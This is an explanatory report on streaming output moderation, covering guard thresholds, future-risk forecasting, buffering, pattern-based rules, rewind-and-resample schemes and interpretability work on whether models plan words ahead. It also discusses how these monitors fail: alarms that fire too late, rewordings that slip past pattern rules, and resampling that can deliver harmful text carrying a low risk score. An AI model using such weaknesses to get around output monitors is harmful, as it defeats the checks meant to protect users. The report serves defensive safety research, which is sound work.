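# Can streaming output moderation catch content a model has already committed to?

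## How streamed text is checked, and what it means for a model to be committed

Streaming output moderation means checking a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still producing it. Chat products usually display an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so a safety classifier that runs alongside the display has to judge unfinished text. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have found signs that a model sometimes settles what it will write before the words appear. The model may therefore be heading for forbidden content for some time before any of it shows up in the text, in which case a classifier that checks only the text may act too late. How serious this problem is depends partly on when each word reaches the reader and partly on what "settles" means, since people use the word for at least three different claims.

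### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To get the next token, it processes the user's prompt and the prefix, which is the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token it could add. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The software can instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end, and the software never holds a draft of the whole answer along the way.

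To produce each token, the model runs through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, a small open model), each of which computes a long list of numbers from the output of the layer below. These numbers are the model's activations, or hidden state. The top layer's numbers determine the next token, but the numbers at every layer depend on the entire text so far. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that they also carry information about much later tokens. Reading the activations requires access to the running model. A researcher with that access can train a probe, which is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts some property of the answer from the activations.

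Products stream text because people dislike waiting, and a full response can take several seconds. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* identifies the time to first token, the delay between sending a question and seeing the answer begin, as critical to how slow a product feels. Streaming shortens that delay without making the model faster, but it also means that users see the beginning of an answer before the model has generated the rest.

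### What a check can see, and when

A guard is a classifier that scores how likely text is to break a policy. If the score is above a set threshold, the system stops. Providers can run a guard on the prompt, on the response as it is being generated, or on the finished response.

Take an invented case. A town runs a treasure hunt and puts up a chatbot to answer questions about it, with one rule: the bot must never reveal where the prize is. Somebody asks what the hunt is like, and the bot replies:

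> The hunt runs through the old town every spring. Teams follow twelve clues written by a local historian. The prize is under the third bench in the rose garden.

Counting each word as one token, that makes 29 tokens, and the trouble is all in the last eleven.

A check on the prompt lets a friendly question through because it has little reason to block it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a more serious example of the same problem, in which the answer to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. A check on the finished response can judge all 29 words in context, but the user has to wait for it. OpenAI's Guardrails library works this way by default, holding the whole answer until every check has passed, according to its documentation page *Streaming vs Blocking*.

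The streaming guard sits between the two. *FreoStream* (2026) defines it formally. At step $t$, the guard takes the prompt, the prefix and the newest token, and returns a verdict (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). It cannot see later tokens, so after "historian" it has read eighteen harmless words and no mention of the bench.

| Check | What it has read when it decides | What the reader has seen by then |
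|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | the question | nothing |
| On each new word, with words shown at once | everything up to the current word | the same words |
| On each chunk, with chunks held until cleared | everything up to the end of the waiting chunk | only the cleared chunks |
| On the finished reply, held until cleared | all 29 words | nothing |

The middle rows differ in whether text is scanned before or after it is sent. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode, in which the service buffers each piece of the response and scans it before sending it. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval at 50 characters. At that interval, the third chunk of the 159-character treasure-hunt reply would run from the end of "historian" to around "rose". A guard that detected the problem in that chunk could withhold it,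 and the reader would see only two sentences about clues. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so an alarm blocks only what comes after it.

Background scans vary in how far behind they may run. *Content filtering*, Microsoft's 2024 documentation for the Azure OpenAI service, guarantees that the service's asynchronous filter will send a signal within roughly 1,000 characters of a violation. The whole reply is about a sixth of that length, so the bench could be displayed, read and copied before the stop arrived, even if the filter classified it perfectly.

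Other arrangements mix holding and showing. *SentGuard* (2026) releases text one verified sentence at a time, on the argument that single tokens are too fragmentary to judge and produce unstable verdicts and false alarms. For users who may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay the stream while it runs additional checks, and if a check fails, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* puts it, "no tokens show up". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar pause for some requests in those two fields. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, can intervene in mid-stream. The sample in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response that has got as far as "Hello.." before the stop, with a machine-readable note that a classifier ended it. (A refusal that the model itself writes arrives as ordinary text and involves no guard.)

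### Scores, thresholds and the place where the harm begins

Many streaming guards are themselves language models, so they can be confused with probes. A probe, as the term is used here, reads the activations of the model that is writing the answer, which may contain information the text doesn't show. Lenin and colleagues' guard is a small language model with a linear classifier on top of its last layer. The classifier reads the guard's own activations, computed from the text of another model's answer, which makes it a text guard rather than a probe.

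For every response token, Lenin and colleagues compute $p_t$, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. They stop the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. They use two conditions because a single threshold would fire on every isolated spike, while requiring a long run of high scores would miss a harmful two-word answer. Once the rule has fired, later scores can't change the verdict.

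Suppose such a guard scores "under" at 0.40, "third" at 0.72 and "bench" at 0.90. It fires at "bench", the twenty-fifth word. If the sentence had instead been "The prize is under lock and key until Sunday", the first four words and every score up to that point would have been the same. A provider who lowered the thresholds to catch the leak at "under" would therefore also cut off the harmless sentence. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous opening, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a procedure.

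The onset is the first token at which the forbidden content is visible in the text. Here that is "bench", because a reader who had only reached "third" could not yet tell. Other researchers place it differently. Lenin and colleagues label the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe, and an annotator who could see the complete reply would probably start that span at "under" or even at "The". Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, test their guard on a benchmark that marks sentences rather than words, and count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, here "garden". A guard that stopped the reply at "third" would be late by the span label and early by the other two measures. For this reason alone, comparing figures across papers requires some care.

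### Three senses of "committed"

Suppose the treasure-hunt bot is partway through its second sentence. What would it mean for the bot to be already committed to naming the bench?

In one possible sense, a model is committed when the outcome is *readable*, meaning that a probe could predict it from the activations. Dong and colleagues trained probes, small networks with one hidden layer, on activations taken at the end of the prompt, before the first token of the answer. The probes predicted how long the answer would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. On the choice tasks they did clearly better than chance. This shows only a modest sort of commitment, because a forecast that beats chance can still leave the outcome open. The forecast may also rest more on the prompt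 than on any plan, since a user who asks outright where the prize is makes a leak more likely, and the activations certainly encode the question.

A stronger claim is that the activations which encode the outcome also *cause* it. Activations can predict an answer without causing it, so testing this claim requires changing them and seeing whether the answer changes, as in the experiments on how models choose rhymes. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B work through short arithmetic questions and give a yes-or-no verdict at the end. A linear readout of the activations tracked the model's current preference between yes and no, with a correlation of about 0.95 within a given prompt format. But when they changed the activations in a small pilot experiment, the preference moved only slightly and rarely flipped, and the final answers did not reliably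 change. The intervention may have been too crude to produce a larger effect.

The remaining possibility is that the outcome is *settled*, meaning that nearly all the likely continuations lead to it. To test this without looking inside the model, one can sample a hundred continuations of the same prefix (researchers call them rollouts) and count how many name the bench. The rollouts have to be sampled randomly. Under greedy decoding, a continuation from any point reproduces the rest of the same answer, so every prefix would look committed, which Zhang and colleagues point out is a tautology.

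For questions with two possible answers they avoid sampling altogether. They add up the probability the model assigns to specified phrasings of "yes", do the same for "no", and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A value of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability the two answers share. The commitment time is the first token before onset that meets three conditions: the favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives, the margin is at least 2 in either direction, and the favoured answer stays the same until onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset. If the treasure-hunt bot committed to the bench at "clues", the thirteenth word, its lead would be twelve.

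From here on, this report uses "commitment" in the settled sense, which is the useful one for moderation. However, we can only establish afterwards that the favourite never changed again. When a guard checks the thirteenth word, the favourite may still flip at the sixteenth. Zhang and colleagues report that simple rules applied during generation can signal commitment too early, although detectors they calibrated did work in their controlled tasks.

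Estimates of commitment also depend on which models produce the sampled continuations. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to predict future risk, which is roughly the average harmfulness of continuations sampled from a pool of four models. The result estimates where a prefix of this kind tends to lead. The model writing the text may be much more or less committed than that estimate suggests.

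### What counts as stopping in time

A model can be committed, in any of these senses, to text that the user has not yet seen. The bot may be certain to name the bench from the thirteenth word on, but at the twenty-fourth the bench has still not been mentioned on anyone's screen. The provider's software, which runs outside the model, can end the stream whether or not the model is committed. The guard's computing time is not necessarily an obstacle either. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and even the slowest was slightly faster than an 8-billion-parameter model producing one token.

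The difficulty is therefore in recognizing harmful content early without cutting off many harmless answers. An ordinary classifier can miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Lenin and colleagues add two errors that come with streaming, which are flagging a partial response that would have stayed safe and flagging unsafe text only after it has reached the user. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Any claim about early detection should therefore include the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that a guard stops, because a guard could avoid ever being late by stopping every reply at its first word.

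"In time" has two reasonable meanings. Under the strict one, the stream stops before onset, so exposure, the harmful text that reaches the reader, is zero. If the bot's words go straight to the screen, the guard must fire by "third", before the text shows any sign of harm. The guard can wait until "bench" if the provider holds each word until the guard has cleared it.

The looser meaning is that the stream stops before the reader has enough to do harm. A treasure hunter who has read "under the third bench in the" still can't tell which of the town's many benches is meant until "rose" appears. How much time a guard has depends on the content. Stopping a long technical procedure after the first step may prevent nearly all the harm, but a home address or a password is complete within a few tokens of its start. Kavumba and colleagues' rule gives a guard until the end of the offending sentence,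 which is early enough for the procedure but too late for the password. Microsoft advises developers who use its asynchronous filter to consider redacting text that it flags late, which removes the text from the screen but doesn't help if the reader has already seen it.

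## Theory: what a prefix reveals and what holding text back achieves

A guard can stop a reply before the onset only if something available at that moment makes the harm predictable. Predictability has an exact definition, which we can use to work out, before looking at any experiment, what a probe could add to a text guard and how much a provider gains by delaying the text.

### Future risk

Return to the treasure-hunt bot at the moment when it has written "The prize is under". Suppose someone samples 100 continuations of that prefix, and 30 of them name the bench while 70 go on to "lock and key" or something equally harmless. The future risk of the prefix is then 0.3. Kavumba and colleagues, who train their guard StreamGuard to predict this quantity, define it as

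$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[\,O(x,\, y_{\le t}\,\tilde y)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix of $t$ tokens, and $\tilde y$ is a continuation drawn from some distribution $q$. The judge $O$ gives the finished reply a harm score between 0 and 1. If the judge only ever answers 0 or 1, $V$ is the probability that the reply turns out harmful. (With a graded judge, 0.3 could also mean that every continuation is mildly objectionable, which is a different problem. The examples below assume a yes-or-no judge.)

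Sampling gives only an estimate of the probability. If the true probability is 0.3, the standard error with 100 independent continuations is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 100}$, or about 0.05. Kavumba and colleagues draw 16 continuations per prefix, for which the same formula gives about 0.11.

If $q$ is the distribution of the model that is actually writing, commitment in the settled sense means that $V$ has come close to 0 or 1 and stays there. Until then, $V$ moves with each word. Suppose 40 of the 100 continuations have "the" as their next word, and all 30 leaks are among them. $V$ rises to 0.75 if the bot writes "the" and falls to 0 if it writes anything else. The average of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$, which is where $V$ started. A correct forecast always equals the weighted average of its possible next values, so nobody can know which way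 it will move until the software draws the next token.

### When a stop is worth its cost

How high should $V$ be before the guard stops the reply? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard answer, which is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let $c_w$ be the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless reply and $c_m$ the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping has an expected cost of $(1-V)\,c_w$, and letting the reply run has an expected cost of $V c_m$. Stopping is the better choice when

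$$V \ge \frac{c_w}{c_w + c_m}$$

If a leak is nine times as bad as a wrong stop, the threshold is 0.1, and the bot should stop at "under". If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the bot should continue. A $V$ of 0.3 justifies a stop only if a leak is at least 7/3 times as bad as a wrong stop. It can thus be right to stop a reply that is probably harmless, just as a bank in Elkan's example can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

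Even with a perfect forecaster, a low threshold can stop many harmless replies. Suppose that 10 replies in 1,000 would turn harmful and the guard stops a reply whenever $V$ reaches 0.1. On average, at least a tenth of the stopped replies would have become harmful. Since only 10 replies would turn harmful, the guard can stop up to 100, of which up to 90 would have stayed harmless. This gives a false positive rate of up to about 9%. How close a real system would come to this limit depends on how often harmless replies pass through an ambiguous stretch.

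Real scores also need correcting before they can be compared with the threshold. Training sets for guards contain a far higher share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does. In the one behind *SentGuard*, slightly more than half of the examples are unsafe or uncertain. Elkan derives the correction for a change of base rate, assuming that harmful and harmless examples each look the same in both settings. A score of 0.9 from a guard trained on an even split means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live replies turn harmful, the prior odds are 99 times lower, so the odds become 9 to 99 and the probability is about 8%. Some classifiers also rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, and for those Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically.

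The formula treats the decision as final, but a streaming guard can decide again at the next token. Take $c_w = 1$ and $c_m = 9$, with the bot at "under". Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.7, and letting the reply run unchecked has an expected loss of 2.7. The guard could also wait for one more word. In 60 cases out of 100, that word removes the danger and there is no loss. In the other 40, the word is "the", $V$ is now 0.75, and stopping has an expected loss of 0.25. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$, much less than stopping at once. Waiting works here because "the" reveals none of the password. If the very next token could be a complete password, waiting could expose it, and the simple threshold would apply.

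### Whose continuations?

When $q$ mixes several models, as in the four-model pool that Kavumba and colleagues use, the future risk is the weighted average of the individual models' risks.

In a hypothetical pool of ten equally weighted models, three always name the bench after "The prize is under" and the other seven never do. The pool's future risk is 0.3, although each model is fully committed and has a risk of 0 or 1. A guard that has learned the pool's average gives a score of about 0.3 whichever model it is monitoring. With a threshold of 0.1 it stops all ten models, seven of them wrongly, and with a threshold of 0.5 it stops none and misses the three that name the bench. No threshold can separate the two groups, because the ten prefixes are identical.

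The guard needs training on the right continuations, not access to the model's activations. A provider can sample those continuations from its own model and train a text guard on them. This makes the guard less portable, since the provider would have to repeat the work for each new model. Kavumba and colleagues use a pool of models partly to avoid depending on one model's habits. Their results vary with the model that supplies the continuations. A guard trained only on continuations from Llama 3 8B stopped 93.8% of unsafe responses on time, compared with 85.9% for one trained only on continuations from Qwen2.5 7B.

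### Do the activations contain anything the text lacks?

For an ordinary language model, a probe has no more information than a text guard.

Nearly all current chatbots are transformers with causal attention, which means that the computation at each position can draw on that position and earlier ones but not on later ones. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) puts it in its set-up, the hidden state at position $t$ therefore depends only on the tokens up to $t$. Write $T$ for the complete text the model has processed, prompt and prefix together, $H$ for the activations, and $F$ for the rest of the reply. For a given model, $H$ is a fixed function of $T$. Someone who has $T$ could compute $H$, so learning $H$ as well cannot change the forecast:

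$$P(F \mid T, H) = P(F \mid T)$$

$F$ otherwise depends only on the random draws that pick the coming tokens, which haven't happened yet. If the model's own future risk is 0.3, neither the text nor the activations can reveal whether the reply will turn out harmful.

The equation leaves open whether the activations might contain less information than the text, since a network could discard some of its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens. The components of a standard transformer are smooth (technically, real-analytic) functions of its parameters. As a result, for any two different texts, the parameter settings that produce the same final state form a set of measure zero. A random starting point misses that set with probability one, and training by gradient descent for a finite number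 of steps doesn't move the model into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same state.

They also recovered the text from the activations. Their algorithm needs the states at every position in one layer. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, keeps that token, and repeats the process at each later position. The proof doesn't rule out collisions built by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input), and it doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. Neither exception gives the probe an advantage over reading the text, because merging two states leaves the activations with less information than the text.

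So why would anyone use a probe? Because having information is different from being able to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's theory, where the observer can compute without limit, an encrypted message tells as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. Decrypting it adds nothing, by a theorem called the data processing inequality: no processing of data can increase its information about something else. In practice the decrypted message is obviously more useful. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a family $\mathcal F$ of allowed predictors and define

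$$I_{\mathcal F}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal F}(Y) - H_{\mathcal F}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal F}(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal F}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest loss with it. If the family includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary Shannon information. For a limited family, computation can create usable information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the point to the representations that neural networks learn, which cannot have more Shannon information about a label than the input has but can have more that is usable.

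Suppose that, in a variant of the treasure hunt, the prompt tells the bot to name the bench only to visitors whose ticket number is divisible by seven, and a visitor gives the number 3871. A small text guard that cannot do division can only go by the base rate of one in seven, so its best estimate of the future risk is 0.14. But 3871 is $7 \times 553$, so the true risk is close to 1 if the bot divides correctly and obeys the rule. A probe might be able to pick out the result of that division with a weighted sum of the bot's activations. The usable information about the outcome would then be 0 bits for the small guard and up to 0.59 bits for the probe, even though both had access to the ticket number. A larger text guard that could divide would do as well as the probe.

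At the extreme, such a guard could be a second copy of the chatbot run on the same text, with activations identical to the first copy's. A guard that receives the text can therefore find anything a probe can, but it may have to be as large as the chatbot to do so. The probe reuses computation the chatbot has already done, so its advantage should be greatest when the outcome depends on a long calculation and smallest when a few words give it away. This advantage holds only in principle, because a probe that takes a weighted sum at one layer is itself very limited, and the theorem about recovering text doesn't imply that such a simple probe can find the answer.

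All of this assumes that the text guard receives everything the model receives, which is often untrue in deployed systems. If a provider puts the rule about ticket numbers in a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, which users don't see) and gives the guard only the visitor's question and the reply, the model's activations depend on a rule that the guard doesn't receive. No amount of computation will recover it. The same applies to retrieved documents, images, earlier turns of the conversation, and reasoning that the model writes before its answer and the product hides, when the guard doesn't receive them. In these cases a probe has more information in Shannon's sense too. A provider can remove that advantage by passing the missing material to the text guard.

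The argument also depends on knowing which model is writing. If it could be any of several, the activations may give the guard some information about which one it is, as in the pool of ten. The argument further requires that the random draws be unpredictable and that only the text influence the activations. That last condition fails if software injects noise into the activations or carries a separate memory from one conversation to the next.

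### What delay buys

A much simpler way to give a guard more text to judge is to delay what the user sees. Suppose a guard needs $d$ tokens of harmful content before it fires, and the software keeps the display $h$ tokens behind the model. The user is then exposed to $\max(0,\, d - h)$ harmful tokens. Holding back ten tokens protects the user as much as making every alarm fire ten tokens earlier would, and it adds only delay, whereas earlier alarms tend to produce more false positives.

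*SentGuard* calculates the time involved. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the reply, $v$ the number of tokens the model generates per second, $M$ the number of chunks and $D$ the duration of one check. Without checks, generating the reply takes $N/v$ seconds. The paper's test responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check took 36 ms. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, generation takes 3.2 seconds and each chunk of ten tokens takes 200 ms. The last column of the table ignores the time the model needs to process the prompt.

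| Arrangement | Total time | With these numbers | First words appear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check after the end | $N/v + D$ | 3.236 s | 3.236 s |
| Generation pauses for a check after each chunk | $N/v + MD$ | 3.776 s | 0.236 s |
| Each check runs while the model writes the next chunk | $N/v + (M-1)\Delta + D$ | 3.236 s | 0.236 s |

In the last row, $\Delta = \max\left(0,\, D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right)$ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk, or zero if the check finishes first. Here a check takes 36 ms and the next chunk takes 200 ms, so $\Delta$ is zero and only the final check adds delay. $\Delta$ stays zero up to about 278 tokens a second. At 320, the fastest speed tested in the paper, checking in parallel adds roughly a tenth of a second in total, while pausing for each check still adds 576 ms.

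These figures come from replaying finished responses with an average checking time, so they don't account for uneven chunks or for queues when the guard is busy. The chunks are also shorter than the word "sentence" suggests, because the software splits at commas as well as full stops. Still, the margin at ordinary speeds is wide, and a reader loses very little by waiting about a quarter of a second for the first words and then seeing text arrive in short bursts.

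The guard in this system is a 4-billion-parameter model that Yu, Wang and their co-authors trained on complete and partial responses. They labeled a partial response as safe if it ended before the sentence where the full response turns unsafe. The guard therefore learns to detect when a response has turned unsafe rather than predict that it will, so it is designed to rely on the buffer's delay. Training on partial responses raised the share of unsafe responses that the guard caught in the first chunk from 54% to 83% on WildGuardTest, a public set of prompts and responses.

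Across five benchmarks, the guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The 90.5% figure counts chunks from the start of the response, not from the onset of the harm, so it doesn't show how often the guard caught the harm before it was released. An alarm in the second chunk is in time if the harm begins there, but too late if it began in the first chunk, which the software has already released. The guard flagged an average of 80% of unsafe responses in the first chunk, and the paper doesn't report how many of the rest had already turned harmful by then.

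Delay is also limited because harm can accumulate from parts that are each innocent, and no guard can overcome this by judging the current chunk more accurately. Suppose the bot had first mentioned the rose garden as a pleasant place to begin, and only later said that the prize was under the third bench there. The first half of the secret would have been on the screen before anyone had reason to object. *SentGuard* acknowledges that released text cannot be withdrawn and that its buffer doesn't eliminate all exposure.

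### Rules that a guard can enforce exactly

Holding text back gives a guarantee, rather than a detection rate, for one kind of policy. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) considers rules that forbid a combination of two text patterns. A rule for the treasure hunt might forbid any reply that contains both the word "bench" and the word "rose". The guard scans each chunk before releasing it. If the chunk completes a forbidden pair, the guard withholds it and ends the stream.

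Patterns that straddle chunks are hard to catch. Rescanning the whole reply after each chunk would catch them, but the work grows with the square of the reply's length. Rescanning only the last few characters can miss a match when the pattern can span an arbitrarily long line. Frost's guard instead tracks every unfinished match for each pattern and updates this record one character at a time.

Word endings need special care because the next chunk can extend a word. In Frost's example, the forbidden pair is "color" and "shape", as whole words. The first chunk is "color", which matches for now because the text ends there. The second begins with "s", which makes the word "colors" and cancels the match. The third contains "color" followed by a space, so that match is permanent. The fourth is "shape", which the guard withholds at once, although another "s" could have followed and made it harmless.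 This is the "under lock and key" problem at the scale of a single letter, and Frost resolves it by defining the rule to apply to the text so far.

The theorem states that this guard makes the same decision at every chunk boundary as one that rescans the entire reply, however the software splits the text. The proof uses induction over characters to show that the stored record always matches a fresh search, then induction over chunks. The incremental and rescanning guards made the same decisions in all 101,653 test cases, which used a company's production rules. Frost founded that company and ran the tests, which nobody outside it had reproduced, but readers can check the proof themselves.

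The guarantee can be exact only because the rule is itself a text pattern. Whether the text contains both words can be checked from the prefix alone, without forecasting or judgement. The guarantee therefore covers only those words. The bot could write "the third seat among the roses" and pass, or write "The rose garden has no bench" and needlessly lose its last chunk. In the original reply, "under the third bench in the" would reach the reader before "rose" completed the pair, so the check would act in time under the loose standard but too late under the strict one. Frost therefore describes the method as a backstop, to be used alongside guards that judge meaning. The theorem also assumes that no text bypasses the check, and red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, have found a flaw in how a system released text.

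### Rewinding instead of stopping

A provider that holds text back can discard the offending part and let the model try again instead of ending the stream. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this one claim at a time, where a claim is a stretch of text that ends at a natural break such as a full stop or a new line. At each break, a guard scores the text so far. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the scores for the harm categories by a set margin, the software deletes the latest claim and samples a new one from the same point. If the model seems stuck, the software perturbs its stored activations, for example by adding noise, to get more varied attempts. On prompts with adversarial suffixes, this took about seven seconds per answer, or under five with caching, compared with more than 40 seconds for writing ten full answers and keeping the safest.

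Kang and colleagues also offer a certificate. They run the system on calibration prompts, average the guard's risk scores for the answers, and compute a ceiling that the true average exceeds with only a small probability $\delta$. For example, with 500 prompts, an average score of 0.02 and a $\delta$ of 5%, their formula gives a ceiling of just under 0.04.

This certifies less than the phrase "certified safe" suggests. The proof bounds the average risk over answers, although the theorem is worded as if it covered each individual answer. The average can be 0.04 even if four answers in a hundred are entirely harmful. The risk is also measured by the guard's scores, so harm that the guard fails to recognize counts as zero. The guarantee also requires live prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, which an attacker will try to prevent. Kang and colleagues list the dependence on the guard's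 quality and the danger of changing prompts among their limitations.

They also assume that if the guard rejects a reply at any intermediate point, it would reject the complete reply too, which they call the risk cascade. But later text often makes a suspicious opening harmless. For example, "Some people believe the prize is under the third bench" looks like a leak, but it is harmless if the next sentence is "They are wrong."

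On this assumption, they argue that their procedure produces the same distribution of answers as sampling complete replies and discarding those the guard rejects. This is true if the chance of passing each check is the same whatever came before, but not in general. Suppose the model opens with claim A or claim B, each half the time, and both pass. After A the next claim always passes, and after B it passes one time in ten. Discarding complete replies would leave A in 91% of the surviving answers, since most replies beginning with B would fail. Resampling claim by claim leaves A in only 50%, because once B has passed, the software keeps it and retries the second claim until one passes.

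Prefix B has a future risk $V$ of 0.9 by the guard's own standard, but a check that looks only at the text so far approves it. The problem is worse when the model is so committed that every new attempt at the next claim is harmful. If the guard misses one harmful wording in ten, the software will discard about nine attempts on average and then deliver a harmful one with a low risk score.

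## Interpretability experiments: do models choose later words in advance?

Rhyming verse is a good way to test whether a model chooses words early, because researchers know in advance where the rhyme will fall and how it must sound. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that Claude's activations represented "rabbit" before it had written any of that line, whereas a model that improvised would not search for a rhyme until the seventh word.

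### Suppressing "rabbit"

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to re-express them as a list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to correspond to one recognizable concept. The line break between the two lines is itself a token, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active there.

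The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at that token and let the model continue. It wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the ending and the comparison that led up to it. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering towards "green" had an effect only when applied at the line break.

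If researchers change a model's features but not the prompt, and the ending changes, then those features can influence the ending. A probe that predicts the ending from the model's activations doesn't show this. For example, a probe might predict "rabbit" from the activations at the line break because they probably encode "grab it", the words just before, and "rabbit" is an obvious rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning.

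The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The result also doesn't show commitment in the sense of a settled outcome, because two candidate words were active at the line break and rollouts from that point might well end in different words.

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write that word or concept later, beyond the next token. In *backward planning*, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the target. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this is backward planning only if that representation helps produce the next word, "is". That seems unlikely, since "is" would follow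 whatever the capital was called. In the couplet, by contrast, "like a starving" depends on the model's representation of "rabbit".

Backward planning leaves traces in the visible text before the onset, and a text guard could learn to recognize them. With forward planning alone, the words before the target would be the same whatever the target was, so they would give the guard no extra warning.

### Moving the rhyme in open models

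Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Later researchers instead studied models that anyone can download, and several used simpler methods than a transcoder.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing". To steer from one family to another, they averaged the activations at one token over 85 lines of each family and took the difference. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at the same token of a new line. When they did this at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The clear exceptions were models that already rhymed poorly without steering. At the line break, steering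 had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the information a probe can read from a model's activations with the information the model uses, in 14 models from three families. Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on the activations at the line break to predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. The probes detected rhyme information there in all three families, most clearly in the largest models.

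Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one word, such as a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, let the model write the second line, and counted how often it rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the activations at every layer in four of the models.

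| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. So although a probe can read rhyme information at the line break in the large Qwen and Llama models, that information has almost no effect on the ending. These models rely on "fright" itself for the sound. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, account for about 90% of the effect there. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is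 too large for the small sample to explain.

A strong effect at the line break can also be misleading. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected rhyme words at that position in small models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but the line did not end with the injected rhyme. Jacopin then patched the whole state at the line break in the same model, which avoids the risk of picking the wrong features. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance.

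### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, removed the final word, and had the model complete each line without the first line. Nothing in the prompt then calls for a rhyme, so if the model still produces a word from the right rhyme family, the rest of the line must favor that ending. This happened more often than chance in every model. Steering also changed the middle of the line. Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

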